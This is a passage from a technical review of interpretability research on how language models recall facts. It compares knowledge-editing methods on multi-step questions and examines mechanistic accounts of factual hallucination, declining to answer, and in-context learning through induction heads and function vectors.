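| Final answer, last token | 56.5 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 71.2 | 39.4 | 25.2 |

In complete failures, the entity rarely reaches the last token. When it does in LLaMA3, it first appears around layer 21 of 32 on average, leaving few layers for the second step. In correct cases, it first appears around layer 13 on average. In partial failures, the entity usually reaches the last token, but the answer doesn't follow. Yao, Fang and colleagues suggest that the entity's signal is too weak to start the second step.

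They then tried to repair the failures. Copying the internal value from the end of the entity's phrase to the last token usually worked best for complete failures, as we would expect if information about the entity had never reached that token. For partial failures, back-patching worked better. This method feeds a position's value into another layer at the same position to strengthen the information there.

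The explanation for complete failures is well supported, although a missing entity is probably not the only problem. The relation is also missing more often, and the entity is harder to detect even at the end of its own phrase, so some failures must begin earlier. The evidence for a weak signal is less direct, because PatchScope records only whether the entity is detectable. Back-patching can also give the later stages more layers, so its success might instead mean that the entity arrived too late.

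### Why early and late edits miss the route

On this account, edits in different layers should cause different problems. ROME and MEMIT edit early layers, and the edit takes effect when the subject's representation appears in those layers. Suppose an edit changes the capital of Russia. The Dostoyevsky question never names Russia, so the model may form its representation of Russia only after the edited layers have finished. If so, the model uses the old capital.

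Edits to late layers have the opposite problem. WISE, for example, adds an alternative set of weights to a late MLP layer and switches to those weights when the input resembles an edited fact. If the edit changes Dostoyevsky's citizenship, the early layers still produce "Russia", and the second step may use that answer before the edit has any effect.

Yao, Fang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in LLaMA3. After ROME edits, the model answered 16.7% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step and 7.8% when it was the second. After WISE edits, it answered 49.9% and 67.4% correctly. But WISE did better than ROME even on first-step edits, where it should be at a disadvantage, so the choice of layer can't fully explain the difference. In Qwen2.5, ROME's two scores were almost the same, at 10.6% and 8.3%.

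He and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying the layer while keeping the method the same. When they moved a ROME edit in GPT-J from layer 5 to layer 20, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 3.3% for first-step edits and rose from 3.9% to 10.0% for second-step edits. Late edits also generalised poorly to new phrasings. The subject's keys in different phrasings became less similar in deeper layers, with cosine similarity falling from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

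They then wrote the same fact into six layers between 5 and 20. Average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% with layer 5 alone to 31.6%, but the pass rate on neighbouring facts fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became much more repetitive. The edited answer also blocked the final answer more often, in 55.8% of cases, so putting a fact everywhere a question might need it makes the Mugler problem worse.

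### CaKE: practice with invented tasks

CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) trains the model on short tasks that require the new fact. Suppose the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan. Besides paraphrases of this statement, the training data contain two kinds of task:

- One task says that three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and asks for the country of citizenship of the person in green. The model must identify the person before it can use the new fact, so the fact has to be available in later layers.
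- Another says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page shows the person's country of citizenship. Here the model must recall "Japan" and then use it in a further step.

The tasks use invented clothes and page numbers so that they don't reveal real facts a test might ask about. Another language model, GLM-4-plus, generates the tasks from templates. Training uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small addition to each. CaKE applies LoRA in every layer, so the circuit analysis determines the training data but not which components are edited.

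Yao, Fang and colleagues tested CaKE on MQuAKE-CF, a benchmark of counterfactual edits with questions of two to four steps. The table gives accuracy in percent on the individual steps and on the full questions:

| Method | LLaMA3-8B: steps | LLaMA3-8B: full questions | Qwen2.5-7B: steps | Qwen2.5-7B: full questions | LLaMA3-70B: steps | LLaMA3-70B: full questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.0 | 27.0 | 73.4 | 40.7 | 75.6 | 34.7 |
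| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 75.4 | 10.7 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 82.6 | 11.1 | – | – |
| WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 | 41.2 | 9.8 | – | – |
| LoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 24.9 | 93.1 | 53.2 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 90.6 | 61.4 | 93.5 | 65.4 |

The unedited scores presumably refer to the original facts, since an unedited model couldn't have learned the invented ones. For LLaMA3-8B, the LoRA row shows results for a variant called AdaLoRA.

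### Circuit analysis or richer data?

CaKE more than doubles LoRA's accuracy on LLaMA3-8B, but much of that gap may come from learning the individual facts better. LoRA gets 66% of single steps right. If steps succeed independently and the benchmark has equal numbers of two-, three- and four-step questions, it should answer about 30% of the full questions. Its actual score of 27.6% is close to that, so its main problem could be single facts that it failed to learn or keep. This explanation does not fit ROME, which scored only 17.6% on the full questions, although its single-step accuracy predicts about 66%.

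The 70-billion-parameter model allows a fairer comparison because LoRA and CaKE do about equally well on the individual steps. CaKE's advantage there is 12 points, compared with 30 in the 8-billion-parameter model. On MQuAKE-T, which uses real changes over time, its advantage is only 4 points (94.6% against 90.6%).

Even these 12 points could come from extra training of any kind. Yao, Fang and colleagues report no ablation that replaces their tasks with an equal amount of training on ordinary two-step questions, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the circuit analysis and how much from richer data.

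*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* comes closer to separating the two. Its method, MCircKE, traces the circuit for a multi-step question and applies LoRA only to the components in that circuit. After MCircKE trained GPT-2 Large on the edited fact alone, the model answered 50.4% of the full questions correctly, compared with 35.0% after CaKE and 24.1% after ordinary LoRA. Adding CaKE's data to MCircKE lowered the score to 47.3%. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 54.1% on two-step questions but rose from 41.5% to 49.3% on four-step questions.

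This suggests that the choice of components matters. In a separate test on 1,000 cases, MCircKE scored 67.7%, compared with 39.3% for updating the whole model and 15.1% for updating a random set of edges. The random set is a weak control because the model learned only 26.4% of the single facts that way. MCircKE also has an advantage over CaKE because it traces the circuit on a prompt that chains together the facts a test question will need, so the second step is known before the edit is made.

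Scores also vary greatly between studies. On the second version of MQuAKE-CF, Yao, Fang and colleagues report 8.8% for ROME and 63.1% for CaKE in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* reports a higher score for ROME (39.0%) than for CaKE (35.4%) in Qwen2.5-7B. Differences in the model version or the scoring might explain this reversal, but it makes CaKE's lead over ROME less certain than it appears in the table.

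### When the edited fact is only a stepping stone

A two-step question can be easy for a fine-tuned model if the edit changes the last step, because the correct answer is then the new object, which the model has just learned to produce. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that 241 of 300 two-step test cases for Qwen2.5 had questions of this kind. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model already answered 81 to 89% of them correctly.

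The harder test is the Mugler type, where the new object is only the intermediate entity and the model must go on to a fact it already knew. Shi collected 213 such questions and compared several methods. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the edited sentence and six paraphrases. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
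| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

CaKE's tasks made almost no difference on these questions. In 25 to 56% of their errors, models edited with CaKE or ordinary fine-tuning gave the intermediate entity as the answer, as the edited model did for Mugler. The tasks did help with questions whose answer was the new object. This contrast is strong evidence that much of CaKE's gain on MQuAKE comes from learning to produce that object in more contexts, and that the model still can't use it to reach another fact.

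AlphaEdit, which edits early layers, does much better than CaKE on these questions because the prompt names the edited subject. When only the second step was edited, accuracy with AlphaEdit was only 6 to 12%, as the account of early edits predicts.

Shi then examined the phrase that describes the intermediate entity, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. Before the edit, the phrase's internal state at layer 24 of Qwen2.5 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions. That share rose to only 38% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37% after CaKE. The edited model could name the new entity when asked directly, but in most questions the phrase's internal state was still closer to the old one.

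Replacing that state with the unedited model's representation of the new entity raised accuracy in Qwen2.5 from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the representation of an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The second step was therefore still intact and needed only the right input, much as patching experiments by Yao, Fang and colleagues had suggested for unedited models.

LEGIBLE, the method Shi built on this finding, adds a term to the fine-tuning loss:

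$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the edited model's state at layer $t$ at the end of a phrase describing the entity, such as "the country of citizenship of" the subject $s$. The target $e_t(o)$ is the unedited model's state after reading the new object $o$ in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". Another term keeps the state at the end of the same phrase unchanged for three other subjects. LEGIBLE does not train on multi-step questions, so richer reasoning data can't explain its results. When Shi replaced the target with the vector that the output matrix uses to score "Japan", accuracy fell to 22 or 23%, so moving the state towards the right word's output vector is evidently not enough.

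Surprisingly, models use facts edited with LEGIBLE better than unedited models use their own. Part of the reason may be that unedited models often write out their reasoning and run out of the ten tokens allowed for an answer, while edited models have learned to answer briefly. To control for this, Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite true facts and gave every model examples of direct answers. The rewritten facts still led to more correct answers, 67% compared with 54%. However, LEGIBLE has larger side effects than AlphaEdit. Of the facts Qwen2.5 could recall before the edit about other subjects of the same relation, LEGIBLE preserved 66%, while AlphaEdit preserved 98%.

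## A wrong answer traced: the currency of Malaysia

GPT-2 Medium completes the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called" with "Malaysian" instead of "ringgit". Researchers call this a factual hallucination, meaning that the model gives a wrong answer as if it were right. Yao and colleagues used this example to find where in the circuit recall fails.

Both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" build up before layer 15, where mover head L15H10 extracts "Malaysian", the wrong answer. "Ringgit" rises in rank in layers 20 to 22 but does not overtake "Malaysian".

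Yao and colleagues argue that when the model answers wrongly, it has failed to bring the correct information to the last token in the earlier layers, because the circuit either lacks an effective mover head or has one that selects the wrong information. They also suggest that circuits for the two answers may compete. They illustrate these claims with a single case and don't report how many of the model's errors fit this explanation.

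### Is "Malaysian" really a wrong answer?

The currency's usual English name is "Malaysian ringgit", so "Malaysian" could be the first word of a correct answer. The trace covers only one token, so it can't rule this out. Letting the model generate two or three more tokens would show whether it continues with "ringgit" or something false.

The circuit also depends on which answer the search scored, because ACDC keeps the edges that support one chosen object. If that object was "Malaysian", the search would delete a head that supports only "Ringgit", and the circuit would seem to lack a mover head even if the full model had one. If it was "Ringgit", L15H10 could stay in the circuit only if removing its edges made "Ringgit" less likely, which would be odd for the head that causes the error. A much better test would be to remove L15H10 from the full model and check whether "Ringgit" becomes the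 top prediction.

Competition between components is plausible, since they all add to the same logits, but it doesn't explain why one answer wins. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats inference as an auction in which components with partial knowledge bid to shape the answer. He proves that when they compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can satisfy all four of his desirable properties, which include truthful reporting and no more confidence than the components supplied. For example, if two components each favour "Malaysian" over "Ringgit" by odds of two to one, adding their logits multiplies the odds to four to one and raises the probability of "Malaysian" from 67% to 80%. But confidence grows in the same way when both components favour the correct answer, and Karpowicz notes that excess confidence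 can accompany a true statement. His theorems concern idealised components and don't show that particular heads in GPT-2 compete.

### Missing from the subject, or present but not selected

A model can fail to recall a fact because it never retrieves the answer, or because it retrieves the answer but outputs a different one. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to distinguish these failures in Llama-2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used about 80,000 prompts with a single correct object and took the model's most likely capitalised token as its answer.

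For each error, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the last subject token. If the correct object did not rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they called the error an enrichment hallucination, because the MLPs had not added the answer to the subject's representation. If it ranked that high in at least one layer, they called the error an extraction hallucination, because later attention had apparently failed to select it.

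| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors classed as enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors classed as extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

By this count, most errors in Llama-2 and Pythia occur when the model has already retrieved the answer but fails to select it. However, the threshold is lenient. In Llama-2, the object needs to rank in the top 1%, or 320 tokens, in only one of 32 layers. If ranks were random and independent across layers, an arbitrary token would pass about 27.5% of the time. Real layers aren't independent, so the actual rate would differ, but some of the "extraction" errors probably concern facts that the model doesn't know.

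Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment errors because it contains less world knowledge than newer models. But GPT-J is slightly more accurate than Pythia, so this can't be the whole explanation. The logit lens may work less well on GPT-J's MLP outputs.

The causal evidence is better. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embeddings and kept only the noise that made the model favour the correct object over its original wrong answer. They then used activation patching between the noisy and original runs to see which internal values changed this preference. The values with the largest effect came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for enrichment errors, and from upper-layer attention just before the answer for extraction errors. This supports a real difference between the two groups. But noise can also change the preference just by weakening the wrong answer,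 so the change doesn't prove that the model recalled the fact.

The groups also differ outside the circuit. In extraction errors, the subject's embedding was more strongly associated with the wrong object than with the correct one (inner products of 1.69 and 1.17). In enrichment errors, both associations were weaker (0.81 and 0.47). Noise failed to reverse 86% of enrichment errors but only 45% of extraction errors, as we would expect if the model came close to giving the correct answer in extraction errors. Yu and colleagues also describe the model as less certain when it makes enrichment errors, but the average entropy they report is lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76), which suggests the opposite.

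The Malaysia trace looks like an extraction error because "Ringgit" builds up before the mover head acts. Rephrasing the question would be a simple check. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if it disappears under an equivalent phrasing and a "confabulation" if it recurs whatever the phrasing. If GPT-2 Medium answered correctly after "In Malaysia, people pay with the", that would suggest the fact is accessible without changing the weights. A single success could still be a lucky guess, so the test needs several phrasings.

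Yu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a repair. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$ and the model's wrong answer $y'$, they added this term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MHM}} = -\sum_{l \in L_m} \log p_m^{(l)}(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{l \in L_a} \log \frac{p_a^{(l)}(y \mid x)}{p_a^{(l)}(y' \mid x)}$$

Here $p_m^{(l)}$ and $p_a^{(l)}$ are the logit-lens probabilities for the MLP and attention outputs of layer $l$, and $L_m$ and $L_a$ are the chosen layers. The MLPs learn to produce the correct answer, and attention learns to favour it over the wrong one.

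On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the repaired Llama-2 chat model correctly answered 47.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong when GPT-4 paraphrased them, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of its correct answers, compared with 82.3%, so the extra term reduces side effects. But the training supplies the answer to every question in the paraphrase test, so the higher score there shows that the model learned those answers and doesn't establish that it hallucinates less on new questions.

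### When a common pattern hides a rarer fact

A model that has learned both a common pattern and an exception to it may still apply the pattern to the exception. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies how it arises during training, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

They trained the models from scratch on random tokens so that no earlier knowledge could interfere. In each group of examples, the same four background tokens appeared with 5, 25 or 100 different "dominant" tokens, always followed by the same answer. The background also appeared with one "subordinate" token, followed by a different answer. They measured how often the model gave the dominant answer to the subordinate prompt, relative to how often it gave that answer where it was correct:

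$$\text{RO} = \frac{p(Y_{\text{dom}} \mid P_{\text{sub}})}{p(Y_{\text{dom}} \mid P_{\text{dom}})}$$

If the model gives the dominant answer to 45% of subordinate prompts and 90% of dominant ones, this rate is 0.5.

In many settings, the rate rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. Larger models overgeneralised sooner and recovered sooner. Larger datasets also led to earlier overgeneralisation, but recovery took longer because the model had more exceptions to learn. Huang and colleagues explain the pattern by the share of the training loss that comes from subordinate prompts. At first, the far more numerous dominant prompts make up most of the loss, so training improves the model's answers to those. As their loss falls, subordinate prompts make up more of the remaining loss, and the model begins to learn the exceptions.

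This explanation fits the timing, but training with extra weight on the exceptions would test it more directly. The full recovery may also be specific to the experiment, in which every exception appears once per epoch. A rare fact in ordinary pretraining data may appear only a few times.

Huang and colleagues then used a gradient method similar to EAP-IG to find the circuit that separates the subordinate prompt from a dominant one. Heads that attended strongly to the distinguishing token appeared in the circuit as overshadowing declined, and they disappeared as it grew. In one model, the correct answer overtook the dominant one at layer 5, where head 1 attended to the distinguishing token and passed information to the MLP. This is good evidence that attention to the distinguishing token accompanies recovery, but it doesn't show that the heads cause the recovery.

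To detect an overshadowed word in a new prompt, the method deletes each word in turn and checks which deletion most strengthens the model's existing top candidates. It then searches for the circuit size at which the subordinate answer beats the dominant one by the widest margin. In four worked examples from a fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model, the circuit reversed the full model's answer. In one, the intended token's probability rose from 6.7% to 51.0%, and the dominant token's fell from 91.9% to 2.1%.

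Four examples are too few to tell how often the method detects or corrects overshadowing, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation is still to come. The search also chooses the circuit size that most favours the desired answer, so its success is partly a result of that choice. This raises the same doubt about faithfulness as the circuits that beat GPT-2 Medium on test facts.

Overshadowing in this sense doesn't fit the Malaysia example well. The shared background would be "The official currency of", and the common pattern would favour an answer that many countries share, such as "dollar". The wrong answer, "Malaysian", is too specific to the subject to come from that pattern. The error looks more like a strong association with Malaysia that the relation failed to filter out.

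### Wrong answers that use the normal recall route

A wrong answer that comes from a real association with the subject might be produced by the same process inside the model as a correct one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. In their example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama has strong ties to Chicago, so the same association would give the correct answer to a question about where he studied.

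They blocked attention from the later tokens to the subject and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. They called an error an associated hallucination if this shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated. Many correct answers must also fall below this strict threshold, so some of the "unassociated" errors probably depend on the subject too.

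Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. Disrupting the subject's representation in early layers or the last token's state in late layers affected both similarly. By layer 25, last-token states within each group had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, because each state carried information about its own subject. Among unassociated errors the similarity was about 0.5, as if the model were responding mostly to the wording the prompts shared. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for their strong attention to the subject, so the other similarities are better evidence that these errors and correct answers share a route, although the study doesn't show that the same individual heads are involved.

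The overlap makes these errors hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on internal states and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer (0.5 is chance). The best classifier for Llama scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones. The probability the model gave its own answer scored 0.86 and 0.49 respectively, so confidence was no better than chance at detecting associated errors. The classifier's score of 0.69 suggests that the internal states carry a little information about whether an associated answer is true.

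Training Llama to decline gave similar results. After training on unassociated errors, it declined to answer 82% of new prompts that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the prompts it had originally answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for them to only 33%.

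Associated errors are more common for popular subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most viewed subjects, the shares were 14% and 34%. A model is more often right about popular subjects, but its wrong answers about them are more likely to seem plausible.

These categories don't exactly match Yu and colleagues'. An extraction error requires the correct answer to be present at the subject, whereas an associated error requires only that the wrong answer depends on the subject. The Malaysia error may well be both kinds of error.

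### Failing to decline

GPT-2 Medium is trained only to continue text, so it always produces some answer. Chat models can decline to answer, so when one hallucinates, it has also failed to decline.

In 2025, researchers used attribution graphs to trace this decision in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin (an invented name) plays, the model apologised and declined to answer. Features that promote naming a sport were active, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to any conversation with a user activated this group directly, so declining seems to be the default.

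For a question about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes made the model sound unsure.

The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Some of the "known entity" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" group. Suppressing the "known entity" features strongly enough made the model decline. The circuit seems not to distinguish recognising a person from recalling the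 requested fact.

The researchers had to push features well beyond their normal activity to get clear effects, and activating "unknown name" features alone didn't make the model decline the Jordan question. So the circuit they found is probably only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names:

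$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that is active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. The best features worked for all four types of entity and were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and another responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then added the direction of one feature to the chat model's residual stream as it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. With the "unknown" direction, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every time. With the "known" direction, it declined slightly less often and sometimes invented facts. When they removed the "unknown" direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, refusals dropped sharply. These results are convincing evidence that the "unknown" direction affects whether the model declines, although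 the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors and the effects were weaker in larger models.

They had found the features in the base model, before any chat training, so chat training seems to connect existing recognition to refusals. The "unknown" direction also reduced extraction heads' attention to the entity. This may be one cause of the missing mover head that Yao and colleagues describe, since heads may not read from a subject that the model doesn't recognise. It probably didn't cause the currency error, because Malaysia is a familiar name.

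### Some relations invite invention

Even when a model doesn't know a subject, whether it declines to answer depends on what it is asked. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, using 200 questions for each of 15 relations. They counted any definite answer as a hallucination.

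They expected more hallucinations for relations that a model represents in a simple, general way. In such a relation, a single linear formula turns the representation $s$ of any subject into something close to the representation $o$ of its object:

$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

For each relation $r$, they fitted $W_r$ and $b_r$ on three-quarters of a set of real facts. They then measured how much closer in direction $\hat{o}$ was to the correct object than $s$ was, using the remaining facts:

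$$\Delta\cos = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

A formula of this kind gives an output for every input. For the invented landmark "Tedoso Hall", the output may still point towards the region that represents countries, and the model can answer "United States". In the examples Lu and colleagues give, the country of a landmark scores 0.94 and the constellation of a star 0.92, but the CEO of a company scores only 0.62.

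Across the 15 relations, the more linear ones tended to have higher hallucination rates in all four models, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The correlation was also 0.58 in a model with 123 billion parameters. With 15 relations, a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.84, so these results establish the direction of the effect much better than its size.

Lu and colleagues say their evidence doesn't establish the mechanism. A competing explanation is that some questions are easier to guess. There are few constellations and many possible names for a CEO, so a model may be more likely to guess a constellation than a CEO. The correlation remained when they controlled for how concentrated the possible answers are, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully separate the two explanations. A causal test would be to change the linear part of a subject's representation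 and check whether the model stops inventing answers.

When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on linear relations. Their wrong answers on these relations were also more often of the right type, such as a real but incorrect country. The structure that helps a model recall facts may therefore also make its invented answers more plausible. The "Malaysian" error doesn't fit this pattern, because a nationality is not a currency.

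### How far changing a few heads can go

If one mover head causes an error, changing that head should correct it. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of repair on a much less controlled task than factual recall. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct browsed live websites and had to choose each action from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it tried to use a page element that wasn't on the list, such as a search box on a page without one.

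The researchers looked for the attention heads and MLP layers with the most influence on valid actions. They then tripled the heads' outputs, halved those of three MLP layers, and counted how many hallucinated actions became valid and how many valid actions became hallucinated. The last two columns below apply their rates to 1,000 actions with the same share of errors:

| Components changed | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken | Fixed per 1,000 | Broken per 1,000 |
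|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most influential heads; MLPs 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 14 | 24 |
| All heads in layer 22; MLPs 22 to 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | 29 | 16 |
| All heads in layers 22 and 27; MLPs 22 to 24 | 5.9% | 27.6% | 19 | 186 |

Changing the ten main heads and three MLP layers would do more harm than good, because valid actions are about twice as common as hallucinated ones. Even the best of many combinations removed less than a tenth of the errors.

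Disrupting single components didn't reproduce the natural errors either. Amplifying the MLP in layer 15 tenfold turned a valid action into a meaningless string, whereas the agent's own errors were well formed and described plausible actions, such as searching by make and model. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. The agent also relied on different inputs for different decisions. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same element before and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

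Using a whole direction in the residual stream worked much better than using selected heads. A linear classifier could predict a hallucinated action before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering the model along a direction learned this way, at the point where it begins to name the page element, fixed up to 85% of errors and broke 7% of valid actions. Steering was much less effective when the same actions were presented as a numbered list instead of as JSON, so the direction must depend partly on the layout of the prompt.

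Errors can also spread from one step to the next when a model writes out several steps of text. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) checked the facts that models recalled while reasoning towards an answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, 41.4% of reasoning traces without a false fact ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with one. Hard questions probably explain some of this gap, since they make both kinds of error more likely. Repairing the last recall step would come too late if the model was already relying on a false fact it had written earlier.

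A web agent has to choose and copy one of the valid actions in its prompt, while GPT-2 Medium has to retrieve "Ringgit" from its weights. Head-level repair might therefore work better for simple facts. GPT-2 Medium already ranks the correct currency among its top ten tokens for 25 of the 30 countries in Yao and colleagues' dataset. A test could weaken L15H10 on all 30 prompts and count how many correct currencies reach first place and how many lose it. This would show whether the head is a useful target or whether correct answers depend on it just as much.

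## Examples in the prompt: from small to smaller

GPT-2 Medium is poor at naming the comparative form of an adjective. In the dataset that Yao and colleagues used, the right word is among its ten most likely tokens for only 7 of 68 adjectives. But the model can often answer correctly if the question follows a demonstration, such as "The comparative form of small is smaller".

The weights are the same in both cases, so the demonstration must change how the model uses them. To find out how, Yao and colleagues extracted one circuit for the question alone and another for the question with the demonstration, then looked for attention heads that were only in the second. These heads attend mainly to the demonstration, and the researchers describe them as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

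### Removing the new heads

Yao and colleagues then removed the new heads for five relations and, as a control, removed randomly chosen heads instead. The first column of numbers below shows how many answers GPT-2 Medium ranks in its top ten without a demonstration. The other columns show scores in percent with a demonstration.

| Relation | In top ten, no demonstration | All heads | New heads removed | Random heads removed |
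|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and comparative | 7 of 68 | 62.24 | 32.55 | 58.18 |
| Word and sentiment | 14 of 60 | 89.02 | 55.50 | 88.61 |
| Substance and phase of matter | 12 of 50 | 78.74 | 52.85 | 71.24 |
| Occupation and gender | 19 of 19 | 86.97 | 59.54 | 86.54 |
| Person and occupation | 57 of 821 | 35.17 | 23.27 | 31.60 |

Removing the new heads lowers the score for comparatives by 48% of its original value and the other four scores by 32 to 38%. Removing random heads lowers the scores by only 0.5 to 10%, so the new heads contribute to the answers.

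It is harder to say how much of the demonstration's benefit depends on them. Yao and colleagues call the scores probabilities. The scores can't be shares of correct answers, because no number of correct answers out of 68 or fewer comes to 62.24%, so they are on a different scale from the counts in the first column. For occupation and gender, all 19 answers are in the top ten even without a demonstration, so that row is a doubtful example of a demonstration helping the model answer a question it had failed.

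The control is weak because ACDC selected the new heads for their effect on the correct answer. We would also expect new heads to attend to the demonstration, since the shorter prompt doesn't have one. A better control would be the same question after an unrelated sentence of the same length as the demonstration. Heads that also appeared in that circuit would probably be responding to the longer prompt rather than to the demonstration.

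In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in GPT-2 Small. They extracted circuits for the original texts and for altered versions that lacked the skill under study, then kept only the paths specific to the originals. For a sentiment task with demonstrations, 63% of the edges in these paths also belonged to the paths for induction, compared with 17% in ordinary ACDC circuits. This suggests that induction takes part in learning from examples, and that unfiltered circuits contain much that is unrelated to such learning. But the filtered paths aren't as specific as their names suggest. Removing the paths for learning from examples reduced accuracy to almost zero even on texts that needed only information from the previous token.

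### Copying would give the wrong word

Suppose the question after the demonstration is "The comparative form of tall is". An induction head at the last "is" would find the earlier "is" and copy the word after it, "smaller". The correct answer is "taller", so literal copying can't explain why the demonstration helps.

The demonstration could instead help the model retrieve what it has stored about "tall", indicate which task to do, or make words of the right type more likely. The ablation scores are compatible with all three explanations, and the importance of each probably varies between relations. There are only a few phases of matter, so narrowing the answer to that type helps a great deal. For a person's occupation, an example about somebody else doesn't contain the answer, so the model must either retrieve the stored fact or guess correctly by luck.

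Heads with the attention pattern of induction heads can also carry something more abstract than a word. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". Models learned to answer 7. In Gemma 2 9B, this depended on six heads that attended from the last equals sign to the earlier answers. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those the same heads produced on ordinary sums, accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

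Each head performed only part of the operation. For example, one promoted the number just above the input, and another promoted all larger digits. Similar heads could in principle turn "tall" into "taller", but Ye and colleagues studied arithmetic, ciphers and multiple-choice questions, and adjectives may work differently.

### Function vectors

Yao and colleagues link their new heads to function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A function vector is a single vector that makes a model perform a task without any demonstrations. To build one for a task such as naming antonyms, the researchers proceed as follows:

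1. Give the model many prompts with ten antonym pairs and a new word, and keep the prompts it answers correctly. For each attention head, average the output at the last token. Call this average $\bar{a}_h^t$ for head $h$ and task $t$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations so that they no longer show what the task is. Run the model on these prompts, replacing the output of one head at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
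3. Average this rise over many tasks and select the heads with the largest effect. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues selected 10 of 448 heads.
4. Add up the selected heads' averages for the task:

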